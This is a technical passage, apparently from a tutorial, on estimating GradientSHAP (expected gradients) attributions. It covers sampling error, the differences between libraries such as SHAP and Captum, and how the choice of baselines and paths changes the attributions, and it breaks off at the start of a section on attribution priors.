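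Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain more generally why pairing helps in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Any game is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a group is replaced by its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. In the even part, whatever a player adds on joining one group, it subtracts on joining the complementary group of other players. The Shapley formula weights these two changes equally, so the even part contributes nothing to the Shapley values, and pairing keeps it out of the estimate.

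Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the odd part. In their comparison of 11 methods at about 100 evaluations per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank. On a task with 30 features, its mean squared error was 0.0000042, compared with 0.00011 for permutation sampling and 0.000032 for LeverageSHAP, an improved version of Kernel SHAP.

At 100 evaluations per feature, a table with 30 columns needs about 3,000 evaluations. With one baseline, these take roughly as long as 1,000 gradients, if a gradient takes three times as long as a plain run of the model. Someone who wants Shapley values for such a table has little reason to accept the systematic error of GradientSHAP. An image with 10,000 pixels would need a million evaluations at the same rate, which makes that error much easier to accept.

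### Reporting the uncertainty

The standard deviation of a feature's contributions across the draws, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, estimates the standard error of its attribution. For the four draws in the worked example, this gives 0.23 for feature 1 and 0.76 for feature 2. Feature 2's apparent lead over feature 1 was 0.03, with a standard error of 0.64, so the draws gave no grounds for ranking the features. To calculate these errors, a program only has to keep a running total of each feature's squared contributions, and of the squared differences for any pair of features being ranked.

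This formula assumes independent draws and usually overstates the error for stratified or low-discrepancy positions. In either case, the user can estimate the standard error of one run by repeating the whole calculation with different random seeds and taking the standard deviation of the results, as long as the seed changes the positions. If the user began by selecting a subset of baselines, each repeat should select a new subset. Fixing the seed makes a result reproducible but doesn't reduce its sampling error.

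*SIM-Shapley* (2025) uses a stopping rule for its Shapley estimator that would also suit GradientSHAP. The rule compares the largest standard error of any feature's attribution with the span between the highest and lowest attributions. In the running example, 200 draws give a largest standard error of 0.076 and a span of 0.167, which is poor precision. Reducing the error to 5 percent of the span would require nearly 17,000 draws, though most models with more features have a wider span.

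Small numerical errors can still change which features rank highest. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling five times on fixed models, with 100 background rows per run. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the numerical distance between Kernel SHAP runs looked negligible by their standard. But for one neural network, the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between two runs on the same borrower. Kernel thinning lowered this to 32 percent. Explanations of high-confidence predictions were not reliably stable either.

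The result probably applies to GradientSHAP, although the study did not test it. The borrower data have 10 features and therefore 1,024 groups of features, and the runs could evaluate all of them, so nearly all the disagreement must have come from the random choice of background rows. GradientSHAP also draws its baselines at random, and its randomly sampled positions add further variation.

Hwang and colleagues also tried using cluster centres instead of random rows. The runs then agreed much better with each other, but their average distance from the attributions for the full dataset was about three to eight times as large, so agreement between runs doesn't rule out an error they all share.

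They recommend reporting the distribution of results over several runs, including measures of rank. One such measure is the overlap between the top features in two runs. Another, rank-biased overlap, also considers the order of the features and gives the most weight to the top ranks. For a single explanation, it may be enough to report how often each feature ranked first. If two features keep changing places, it is more accurate to report them as tied.

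## What the software libraries compute

GradientSHAP takes 200 draws by default in SHAP and 5 in Captum. Given the same model, input and baselines, both libraries estimate the same expected gradients, but Captum's default gives a standard error about six times as large as SHAP's. Some other libraries use the name GradientSHAP for a method that estimates a different quantity.

### How SHAP and Captum make their draws

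A user gives SHAP's GradientExplainer a model and a background dataset, then the inputs to explain. *背景知识*, a Chinese blog post on the method, quotes the sampling loop from the TensorFlow version. For each input, the program makes 200 draws by default and can use the same background row as the baseline more than once. If the user sets `local_smoothing` above 0, the program adds Gaussian noise with that standard deviation to the input before blending it with each baseline. SHAP's current documentation lists the same defaults of 200 draws and no noise. The program processes 50 blends at a time by default, which limits memory use without changing the method.

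By default, Captum's GradientShap makes five copies of each input and adds no noise to them, because the noise's standard deviation is set to 0. It gives each copy its own baseline and its own position on the line between that baseline and the input, then averages over the copies to get the attributions. Captum's newer code for hidden layers has the same defaults.

All the copies go through the network in a single batch. With 200 draws for each of eight photographs, that is 1,600 images at once, which may not fit in memory. The user can instead make 40 calls with 5 draws per photograph and average the results, which is just as accurate if each call makes fresh random draws.

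Captum also accepts a function that generates baselines. It calls the function once and draws baselines from the rows returned, so if the function returns only one random row, every draw gives the same baseline.

SHAP explains all of the model's outputs unless the user asks for fewer, while Captum explains one target class per input, which the user names.

### What the input noise changes

The noise option comes from *SmoothGrad* (2017), which addresses the problem that a tiny change to an image can change its gradient a lot. SHAP's notebook *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* suggests that the noise can make attributions smoother and better at capturing correlated regions of an image.

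Captum's code adds no noise by default, but many descriptions present noise as a fixed part of GradientSHAP. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, for example, lists adding Gaussian noise as the first step. Researchers who copy this description and run the defaults therefore report adding noise when they added none.

If the user does turn the noise on, it changes what the method estimates. Let $\varepsilon$ be the noise in one draw. In both Captum and SHAP's TensorFlow code, the noisy input $x + \varepsilon$ replaces $x$ in the blend and in the difference, so the draw contributes

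$$(x_i + \varepsilon_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x + \varepsilon - b)\bigr).$$

This is an ordinary draw for the input $x + \varepsilon$. The average therefore estimates expected gradients averaged over inputs around $x$, and the exact attributions add up to

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[f(x + \varepsilon)] - \mathbb{E}_b[f(b)],$$

the mean output near the input minus the mean baseline output. For a linear model, the noise leaves this target unchanged and only adds sampling error.

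For the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2^2$, independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each feature changes the exact attributions to

$$\frac{5}{6} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3\sigma^2}{2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the attributions are 0.96 and 1.04, so feature 2 now ranks above feature 1. Their total rises from 1.5 to 2. Taking more draws will not restore the original ranking, because the attributions now describe the model's average behaviour around $(2, 1)$ instead of its prediction there.

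The reasonable amount of noise depends on the scale of the inputs. The SHAP notebook uses a standard deviation of 0.5 on normalised images, which is about 11 percent of the range from black to full brightness. In a table with age in years and income in dollars, the same setting would be half a year for age and half a dollar for income. Both libraries apply the same standard deviation to every column of a table, so the columns should be on comparable scales before a user adds noise.

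### Convergence deltas and variances

Captum can return a convergence delta along with the attributions. For GradientShap, the delta is the sum of the attributions minus the change in the model's output from the drawn baseline to the input with noise added. Captum computes one delta for each draw, so 5 draws for each of 3 inputs give 15 deltas.

A single delta is hard to interpret because it compares the slope at one point on the line with the rise over the whole line. For the four draws in the worked example, the deltas are $-0.5$, 0, 2.86 and 0. They average 0.59, the completeness gap. Increasing the number of draws doesn't shrink the individual deltas or their average size. In this example, the mean delta approaches 0 but the mean absolute delta approaches 0.77.

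A user should average the deltas for each input, keeping their signs, before judging the estimate. The documentation for Captum's noise wrapper, which GradientShap uses internally, describes the delta as already averaged, but the code returns one per draw. The average can't reveal an unrepresentative selection of baselines, because each delta is computed with the same baseline as its draw.

SHAP doesn't offer a delta, but `return_variances` returns variances along with the attributions. SHAP's documentation doesn't define them. They could be variances of a single draw's contribution or of the average, which are smaller by a factor of $n$. Users can check by quadrupling the number of draws. The variance of a single draw should stay roughly the same, while the variance of the average should fall to about a quarter. If the returned value falls by about half, the code has divided the single-draw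 variance by $\sqrt{n}$, and the square root of the returned value is not a standard error.

### Leaving out the input difference

With the option `multiply_by_inputs=False`, Captum can also skip the multiplication by the input's difference from the baseline. It then returns the average gradient over the sampled points, in units of output per unit of the feature. This measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, but doesn't divide the output among the features. In the running example, the exact average gradients are 0.67 for feature 1 and 2.17 for feature 2, while the attributions are 0.83 and 0.67.

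Multiplying these averages by the average differences afterwards doesn't recover the attributions. The average differences are 1.5 and 0.5, so the products would be 1 and 1.08. The multiplication has to happen within each draw because the gradient and the difference both depend on the baseline. Captum still returns a convergence delta with this option, but the delta is then the difference between a sum of gradients and a change in output, so it doesn't measure error.

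### Attribution to hidden layers

Both libraries can divide the model's output among the units of a hidden layer instead of the input features. According to the SHAP notebook, a layer close to the output is easier to explain than the original pixels. The notebook uses the seventh layer of VGG16, an image classifier.

The natural approach is to treat the rest of the network as its own model, with the activations as its features. SHAP's TensorFlow notebook, *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet*, does this. It converts the images and the background dataset to activations, which GradientExplainer then blends. Everything above about expected gradients applies to this smaller model.

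Captum's layer version instead blends the original input with the baseline, runs the network on the blend, and takes the gradient with respect to the layer. It then multiplies this gradient by the difference between the layer's activations for the input and for the baseline. This can give a different answer, even with unlimited draws.

Suppose a network has one input $x$, one hidden unit $h = x^2$, and output $h^2$. With baseline 0 and input 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and $h$ is the only unit that can receive the credit. At position $\alpha$, Captum runs the network on $x = \alpha$, so $h = \alpha^2$ and the gradient with respect to $h$ is $2\alpha^2$. The activation changes by 1 overall, so the attribution is

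$$1 \times \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Blending the inputs therefore misses a third of the output. Blending the activations instead gives $h = \alpha$ and a gradient of $2\alpha$, which averages to the correct total of 1. The two calculations agree if the activations change at a constant rate along the line between the inputs, but in deep networks they generally don't. Captum describes its separate Layer Integrated Gradients method as following the straight line between activations, which would give 1 here.

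In SHAP's PyTorch version, the user supplies images and names a layer, but the documentation doesn't specify whether the program blends the images or the activations. To ensure that it blends activations, the user can wrap the later layers as a separate model and pass the activations to it.

When the user names a layer, SHAP computes attributions for the values entering it, while Captum computes them for the values leaving it unless the user asks for the input. Naming the same layer in both libraries can therefore give attributions for different quantities.

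Captum also has a version for individual neurons, which divides a hidden neuron's activation among the input features. It applies GradientSHAP to the neuron's activation instead of the model's output.

### Text and token embeddings

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each with an identification number. These numbers are arbitrary labels, so a gradient with respect to them would be meaningless. The model's first layer replaces each number with an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that the model learned in training. The output has gradients with respect to the embeddings, so libraries apply GradientSHAP to them.

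Captum's layer version of GradientSHAP doesn't blend embeddings when the user names the embedding layer, because it blends the original inputs, which are token numbers. Thirty percent of the way from token 500 to token 900 is 620, the number of an unrelated token, and most blends wouldn't be whole numbers. To blend embeddings, the user has to compute them first and pass them to the rest of the model.

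Each draw then gives a contribution for every number in every embedding. To get one score per token, a program can add them up. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ in the text and $b_t$ the corresponding part of the baseline, the score is the average over draws of

$$\sum_k (e_{tk} - b_{tk})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{tk}},$$

where the gradient is taken at the blend. Adding preserves completeness, so the exact token scores sum to the output minus the mean baseline output. Averaging the numbers instead, or taking the length of the list, doesn't preserve it.

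The blended embeddings don't correspond to text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only 50,000 embeddings in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The point halfway between "good" and "terrible" is almost certainly not one of them, and it need not be close to "average". A blend of two photographs, by contrast, is still an image that someone could feed to the network. The network still returns an output and a gradient for a blended embedding, and completeness still holds, but the scores depend on how the network responds to inputs that no text could produce.

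Interpreto's *Gradient Shap* is a version of GradientSHAP for Hugging Face language models, with 10 interpolations by default. It scores each word by averaging the scores of its tokens. If three tokens of a long word score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the word gets 0.3, although together they contributed 0.9. Choosing the sum instead of the mean preserves this total, so long words no longer look less important just because the tokeniser splits them.

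### Other methods with the same name

Unlike SHAP and Captum, Interpreto takes a single baseline from the user instead of a dataset, and by default adds noise to it with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noisy baseline is used in both the blend and the difference, the attributions sum to the output minus the mean output near that baseline. But the documentation describes the final step as multiplying the embeddings by their gradients and doesn't mention subtracting the baseline. Without the subtraction, completeness generally fails for a non-zero baseline.

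InterpretDL, a library for the PaddlePaddle framework, presents GradientSHAP mainly as a way to reduce noise in gradients. Its image version uses one baseline per image, which is all zeros unless the user supplies another. It also adds noise to the image by default, so the result estimates integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image.

| Default setting | SHAP | Captum | InterpretDL, images | Interpreto, text |
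|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws | 200 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Baselines | Random rows of a dataset | Random rows of a dataset | One, all zeros | One |
| Noise | None | None | 10% of the image's range, on the input | 0.1, on the baseline |
| Output explained | Every model output | The user's target | Probability of the likeliest class | Logit (the score before conversion to a probability) |

InterpretDL's text version adds noise to the point where it takes the gradient but not to the difference from the baseline, so the attributions don't add up to a simple difference between outputs. In the running example with baseline $(0, 0)$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, they would add up to 2.17, while the output is 2 at the input and 2.5 on average around it. The code also scales the noise by the mean of the embedding values, which may be close to zero because positive and negative values cancel, so a noise setting of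 0.1 can add almost no noise.

A Go library from plexusone estimates gradients numerically, by changing each feature slightly and running the model again. The number of model runs per draw therefore grows with the number of features, so the method loses its main advantage over Shapley sampling. A sample configuration uses a step of 0.0000001, which is too small for a model that works in single precision. For a feature with the value 2, the changed value of 2.0000001 would be rounded back to 2, and the estimated gradient would be 0.

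### What a study should report

Because of these differences, "we used GradientSHAP" doesn't specify a calculation. To repeat one, a reader needs the trained model and the exact inputs, together with:

- the library, its version and the framework;
- the output explained, including whether it is a probability or a logit;
- the baselines, how many there were, and how the researchers chose them;
- the number of draws and the random seeds;
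- the standard deviation of any noise, the scale of the inputs, and where the noise enters;
- whether the program multiplied the gradients by the difference from the baseline;
- for a hidden layer, its name, whether the attributions are for its input or output, and what the program blended;
- any later processing, such as adding up colour channels, averaging tokens or taking absolute values.

Captum draws positions with NumPy and noise with PyTorch, which have separate random number generators, so a user may need to seed both to reproduce a result. In SHAP, the `rseed` argument sets the seed for the baselines, positions and noise.

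In version 0.45.0, SHAP changed its result for models with one input and several outputs from a list to a single array. The first item of the list held the attributions of every explained input for the first class, while the first item of the array holds the attributions of the first explained input for every class. An old script that picks the first item still runs, but it may plot the wrong numbers.

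## How the choice of baselines changes the answer

GradientSHAP compares the input with baselines the user supplies, so drawing those baselines from a different population can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution, even for the same model and input. Both attributions can be correct because they make different comparisons.

### The baselines as part of the question

Expected gradients satisfies completeness, so its attributions sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}_b[f(b)]$. They therefore explain why the model gave this output rather than its average output over the chosen baselines. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) interprets Shapley values in the same way, and adds that the average may not be an output that anyone who understands the situation would have expected. *The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that users should start from a contrastive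 question ("why this rather than that?") and choose baselines to match it.

*Do not explain without context* (2021) illustrates this with a credit score,

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{5}{3} \times \text{wages} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \text{savings},$$

and an applicant with wages of 40 and savings of 35, whose score is 90. Suppose a quarter of past customers repaid their loans, with average wages of 52 and average savings of 44. The others defaulted, with averages of 24 and 40. The averages over all customers are then 31 and 41. The model is linear, so each attribution is the coefficient times the applicant's distance from the average.

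| Baselines | Mean score | Credit for wages | Credit for savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 79 | 5/3 × (40 − 31) = 15 | 2/3 × (35 − 41) = −4 | 11 |
| Customers who repaid | 116 | 5/3 × (40 − 52) = −20 | 2/3 × (35 − 44) = −6 | −26 |

The applicant's wages count in her favour when the baselines are drawn from all customers, but against her when they are drawn only from those who repaid. If the bank turned her down, she probably wants the second comparison. "Do not explain without context" argues that the average over all customers would interest her little, because it mostly reflects people who defaulted. But the bank may have good reason to ask how she differs from its usual customers. Whoever picks the baselines can decide whether her income looks like a strength or a weakness, so anyone presenting an explanation should always state which population they used.

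In this linear model, raising her wages by 12 would add exactly 20 points, offsetting the attribution of −20. In a nonlinear model, the attribution also depends on gradients far from her application, and raising her wages alone could have a quite different effect, so the attribution isn't necessarily a good guide to what she should change.

A single baseline is sometimes the right choice. When Mei and Lin explain the change between two forecast runs, the natural baseline is the input to the first run. If they instead sample baselines from a distribution of plausible earlier runs, the attributions explain the difference between the second forecast and the average forecast over that distribution, rather than the change that occurred between the two runs.

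Even when the population is fixed, the random choice of baselines from it can change the attributions. When Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP for one credit applicant, all three main reasons for her unfavourable prediction changed.

### What stands for a missing pixel

With photographs, the choice of baseline is less obvious, and users often pick one image to represent missing information. Sundararajan and colleagues want this image to have a near-zero score and no signal of its own. An image constructed to score near zero could still contain structure, which would then show up in the attributions.

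Black pixels get no credit when the baseline is a black image, although that baseline seems to meet both conditions. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee show an attribution map for a killer whale that leaves out the whale's black parts. In their medical example, a baseline of zeros would give blood sugar no credit for the model's prediction of high risk if a patient's blood sugar were 0, even though that level would be fatal.

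With baselines from a dataset, the whale's black pixels can get credit, because most photographs aren't black there.

Averaging doesn't remove the blind spot entirely, because in a linear model a pixel of average brightness still gets no credit. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows a similar effect for integrated gradients on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions circle around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables received little importance near the centre, where the input is close to the baseline.

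### Comparisons on images and tables

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee considered several ways to represent missing pixels.

| Baseline | Construction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same colour everywhere | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
| Maximum distance | The valid image farthest from the input | It contains a lot of information about the input |
| Blurred | A blurred copy of the input | Pixels similar to their neighbours may get little credit |
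| Uniform noise | Random values over the valid range | Some pixels match the input by chance |
| Gaussian noise | The input plus random noise | It treats neighbouring pixels as independent |
| Training images | Random photographs from the training set | The average takes more gradients to settle |

The tests used 1,000 correctly classified images and 500 gradients per attribution. One test replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the mean or with blurred values and measured how quickly the score for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test itself blurred pixels. Another test replaced a box around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines then performed similarly, and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because most objects are near the middle of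 the photograph.

They didn't name a best baseline, and these tests couldn't have identified one. Deleting a pixel means replacing it with another value, so the test also depends on a choice of how to represent a missing pixel, and it may favour baselines that represent it the same way. Baselines drawn from a distribution may also have needed more than 500 gradients.

Judging the maps by eye isn't reliable either. In one experiment, a digit classifier learned from images whose top-left corner encoded the answer. An edge detector, which ignores the classifier, produced a map that looked right because it traced the digit. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, which the classifier relied on.

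Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar comparison on five tabular datasets with 11 to 561 features. They combined six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP. They then replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how much the F1 score fell. The F1 score is a measure of classification accuracy that allows for unequal class sizes.

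No baseline was always best. Constant, blurred and Gaussian baselines often did well, as did averages over training rows. Uniform noise and maximum distance often did little better than random baselines, if at all, although uniform noise had done well on images. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise may fall outside the distribution of real tabular data, and that the farthest row, which the maximum distance baseline uses, may be an outlier. On the credit card fraud data, where almost all transactions belonged to one class, every baseline did equally well.

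Constant baselines may have done well because Haug and colleagues had rescaled every continuous feature to have mean zero. If the constant was zero, it was also the average row. On unscaled data, a row of zeros could do much worse. The study supports choosing baselines that resemble the data, but it didn't include expected gradients, so it doesn't show that averaging attributions over many such baselines is better than using their mean as a single baseline.

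### When averaging hides or dilutes a contribution

Attributions from different baselines can cancel, as they did for $f(x) = x$ with baselines of −1 and 1. Suppose a model adds 3,000 to a house's price for each square metre of floor area. For a house of 100 square metres, the attribution to floor area is 120,000 if the baseline is a house of 60 square metres and −120,000 if it is a house of 140. These average to 0, so someone who sees only the average could conclude that the model ignores floor area.

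Zero is the correct answer if the question is why the price differs from the average price, because this house has the average floor area. But a feature the model ignores would also get zero. "The Explanation Game" addresses this by considering the distribution of attributions for individual baselines. Here, attributions of 120,000 and −120,000 show that floor area matters.

One could also average the absolute values, which gives 120,000. Hentschel (2026) points out in *Canonical Integrated Gradients* that this defines a different quantity from the absolute value of the average. It also loses completeness. In GradientSHAP, the gradient can change sign along a single line, so the user would have to average over several positions for each baseline before removing the sign, rather than take the absolute value of each draw. It is often simpler to split the baselines into smaller and larger houses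 and explain the price against each group.

Another objection is that equal weights ignore how useful each baseline is for a particular input. In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compute integrated gradients for each baseline and rank the pixels. They then find how many top-ranked pixels they must mask to halve the model's score, and weight each baseline in proportion to the inverse of this number. If one baseline needs 100 masked pixels and another needs 300, their weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

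Tran and colleagues tested this on seven image networks with six baselines: a black image, a white image, two single-colour images based on the input, and two random ones. They used a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures the area under the curve of the model's score, so lower is better. Weighting reduced the average result from 0.0575 to 0.0428 and raised the average overlap between highly ranked pixels and the labelled object from 0.407 to 0.455. Each explanation took about 3.45 seconds instead of 0.60.

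The deletion result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method gives more weight to baselines whose top-ranked pixels lower the score when masked, and the deletion test measures nearly the same thing. The overlap result doesn't have this problem, but if a network relies on the background, an accurate map should overlap less with the object. The comparison also used synthetic baselines, and a black or white image is more likely to be a poor choice than a random training photograph. It is therefore still unclear whether weighting helps GradientSHAP when the baselines come from a dataset.

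Weighting the baselines also makes the attributions add up to a different total: the output minus a weighted mean of the baseline outputs. Because the weights depend on the input, two photographs explained with the same six baselines are no longer compared with the same average.

### Baselines similar to the input

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* that expected gradients often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. If the input shows a dog on grass and the baselines show beaches and kitchens, the grass differs from the baselines as much as the dog does, so any gradient on the grass pixels becomes an attribution.

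They also object to distant baselines on theoretical grounds. Their example is a model that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients attributes 2.5 to feature 1 and 3.5 to feature 2 at the input $(1.5, 1.5)$, but 10 and 6 at $(4, 4)$. It ranks the features in opposite orders even though both inputs lie in the same linear region, where the coefficient of feature 1 is three times that of feature 2.

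Both results correctly explain how the output rose from zero, since feature 2 matters more at the start of the line. They are misleading only for someone who wants to know how the model behaves near the input, which a baseline in the same region shows better. With a baseline of $(1.2, 1.2)$ and an input of $(1.5, 1.5)$, the attributions are 0.9 and 0.3, in the expected ratio of 3 to 1.

For real networks, Yang and colleagues approximate these regions by grouping the training images according to the model's outputs, with nine groups for one network and seven for another. To explain an image, they find its group and draw representative training images from that group as baselines. They tested the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using 20 gradients per explanation. The insertion test adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better.

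| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
| Gradient at the input | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local baselines | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

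Local baselines improved insertion clearly but deletion only slightly. On ResNet-34, the plain gradient did much better on deletion than either method, although Yang and colleagues describe their method as consistently ahead of the others. Local baselines needed fewer gradients. With 5, they scored better on the difference between insertion and deletion than expected gradients did with 20.

The groups are broad. If the nine were of similar size, each would contain about 111 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Smaller groups would bring the baselines closer to the input, but the attributions could then leave out what the user wants explained. If every baseline is a dog, features that all dogs share get little credit, even if the network relies on them to tell dogs from cars. And if the network uses grass to recognise dogs, a map that plays down the grass describes the network less accurately, even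 though it looks better.

### Neutral predictions

Hentschel argues that the standard question should be why the model gave this prediction rather than a neutral one, meaning the best prediction without any information about the case. The neutral prediction is the mean outcome for regression, and for classification it is the class frequencies converted to the scale of the model's logits.

In regression, expected gradients often gets the total about right, because a well-calibrated model's mean prediction is close to the mean outcome. But the individual baselines can have predictions far above or below it. Hentschel instead uses baselines whose own predictions are neutral. His example is

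$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2,$$

where both features are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, so the neutral prediction is 2. The integrated gradients for a baseline $b$ are $(x_1 - 1)^2 - (b_1 - 1)^2$ and $x_2 - b_2$. At the input $(0, 0)$, where the output is 1, his results imply these attributions:

| Baselines | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean input, $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
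| All inputs | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Inputs with a prediction of 2 | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1 |

The mean input gives the wrong total because its prediction is 1, not 2. The other two choices give the same total but divide it differently. Inputs with a neutral prediction tend to have a higher $x_2$ than average, so the input's value of 0 gets a negative attribution.

Real datasets rarely contain inputs with an exactly neutral prediction, so Hentschel gives each row a weight that falls as its prediction moves away from neutral, then adjusts the weights slightly so that their average prediction is exactly neutral. He explained 1,000 predictions of house prices in Ames, Iowa, in 1.5 seconds with 123 baselines, while expected gradients took 18.7 seconds with 1,000 baselines. The two methods' average feature importances had a correlation of 0.996, but the most important feature differed for a sixth to a fifth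 of individual houses.

On small images of digits, the average importance of each pixel also barely changed, with a correlation of 0.989, but the two methods agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55 percent of images. A black baseline typically shared only two or three of the five most important pixels with the neutral method. Neutral baselines reduced the variance from drawing baselines by a factor of 3.83 in the formula above, but by only about 1.08 for the digits.

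These results measure how far other baselines depart from Hentschel's definition. They don't show that his attributions describe the model better, and expected gradients is biased only if the user is asking the neutral question. His own examples include other questions. For instance, someone asking why a bank rejected an application should compare it with accepted applications.

For classifiers, expected gradients can also get the neutral total wrong. Suppose a model gives 90 percent of inputs log-odds of 5 and the rest log-odds of −5. The mean log-odds are 4, but the mean probability is about 0.895, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.14. For an input at 5, expected gradients divides a total of 1 among the features, but the total measured from neutral is 2.86. No input in this example has a prediction near neutral, so the weights can make the average neutral only by mixing the two groups,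 and every baseline still has a confident prediction.

Another way to get a neutral baseline is to train the model to treat a chosen input as neutral. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), each training batch of 99 examples included 33 copies of a baseline molecule labelled positive and 33 labelled negative, so that the model would learn to give it a score of 0.5. These copies take up two thirds of every batch, and the method can't help explain a model that is already trained.

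### Blends that the model never saw

Even if every baseline is a real input, GradientSHAP computes most of its gradients at points between the baselines and the explained input. Halfway between two photographs, both appear at half strength, and the response of a model trained on ordinary photographs to such an image may not reflect its normal behaviour. Sturmfels and colleagues note that these blends generally fall outside the training distribution.

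How unrealistic the blended inputs are depends on how the features are related. Suppose the input house has 300 square metres and 8 bedrooms, and the baseline house has 60 square metres and 2 bedrooms. The halfway blend has 180 square metres and 5 bedrooms, which is plausible. A Shapley calculation instead runs the model on hybrids that take one feature from each house, such as 300 square metres with 2 bedrooms, or 60 square metres with 8. If two features always lie on a straight line in the data, every blend also lies on that line, but most hybrids don't.

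Blends lose this advantage when the relationship is curved. Suppose a table records the side and area of square garden beds. An equal blend of beds with sides of 1 and 3 metres has a side of 2 metres and an area of 5 square metres, but a real bed with that side has an area of 4 square metres.

Realistic blends don't solve the problem of correlated features, because a partial derivative describes what happens when one feature changes alone. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, and take the input $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Every blend then has equal features, as real inputs do. These three models give the same output on all of them:

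| Model | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $5x_1 - 4x_2$ | 5 | −4 |

The attributions describe each formula correctly, but the data can't determine which formula a network learns. With the last model, a user might conclude that a high $x_2$ lowers the output, although $x_2$ never rises without $x_1$. The two attributions sum to 1 in every case, so reporting one total for a group of strongly correlated features is safer than interpreting each attribution separately.

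Noise baselines break correlations more severely, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values and independent noise makes them differ. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest this may be why SmoothGrad produces smooth maps, since the network can no longer rely on a single pixel from a correlated group. If so, part of the smoothness comes from showing the network unnatural images.

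### Curved paths

One can also change the path from baseline to input. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found that attributions computed along the straight line from a black image can pick up noise. In one of their examples, the output hardly changed after the first 30 percent of the line, but the gradients stayed large. Gradients on irrelevant pixels tend to point in similar directions from one step to the next, so they add up instead of cancelling.

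Their method uses a path meant to pick up less noise. At each step, it considers the pixels that haven't reached their final values and moves only the 10 percent with the smallest gradients. Completeness still holds, because the path still runs from the baseline to the input. But the path now depends on the model, so linearity can fail, and the images along the way mix finished and unfinished pixels, much like Shapley hybrids. The user can keep the path closer to the straight line by forcing it through chosen points on that line.

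Guided paths also don't combine easily with GradientSHAP's sampling. A program can take one gradient at any position on a straight line, but on a guided path it has to compute all the earlier steps first, so each new baseline requires computing a whole path.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists further variants, including one that gradually blurs the image and one that follows a learned manifold, an approximation of the set of realistic inputs. Following the manifold may avoid unrealistic blends, but the attributions also depend on how well it matches the data. *FRInGe* (2026) proposes a path through a space of probability distributions.

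The baseline can matter as much as the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares its own path with the straight and guided paths on 500 ImageNet images and scores each by the difference between insertion and deletion.

| Path | Black baseline | Mean colour | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
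| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

With a black baseline, the spectral path scores more than twice as high as the straight line. With a blurred baseline, the straight line scores within 0.01 of the spectral path and higher than the guided path.

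## Uses in model training and in science

Most users compute attributions for a model they have already trained, but Erion and colleagues also used them during training to change what the model learns. Scientists have used GradientSHAP on models with far too many inputs for Shapley sampling.

### Attribution priors

Training normally adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise a loss $L$, which measures the model's errors on the training data. An attribution prior adds a penalty on the attributions, so training minimises

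$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, \Omega\bigl(\Phi(\theta)\bigr).$$

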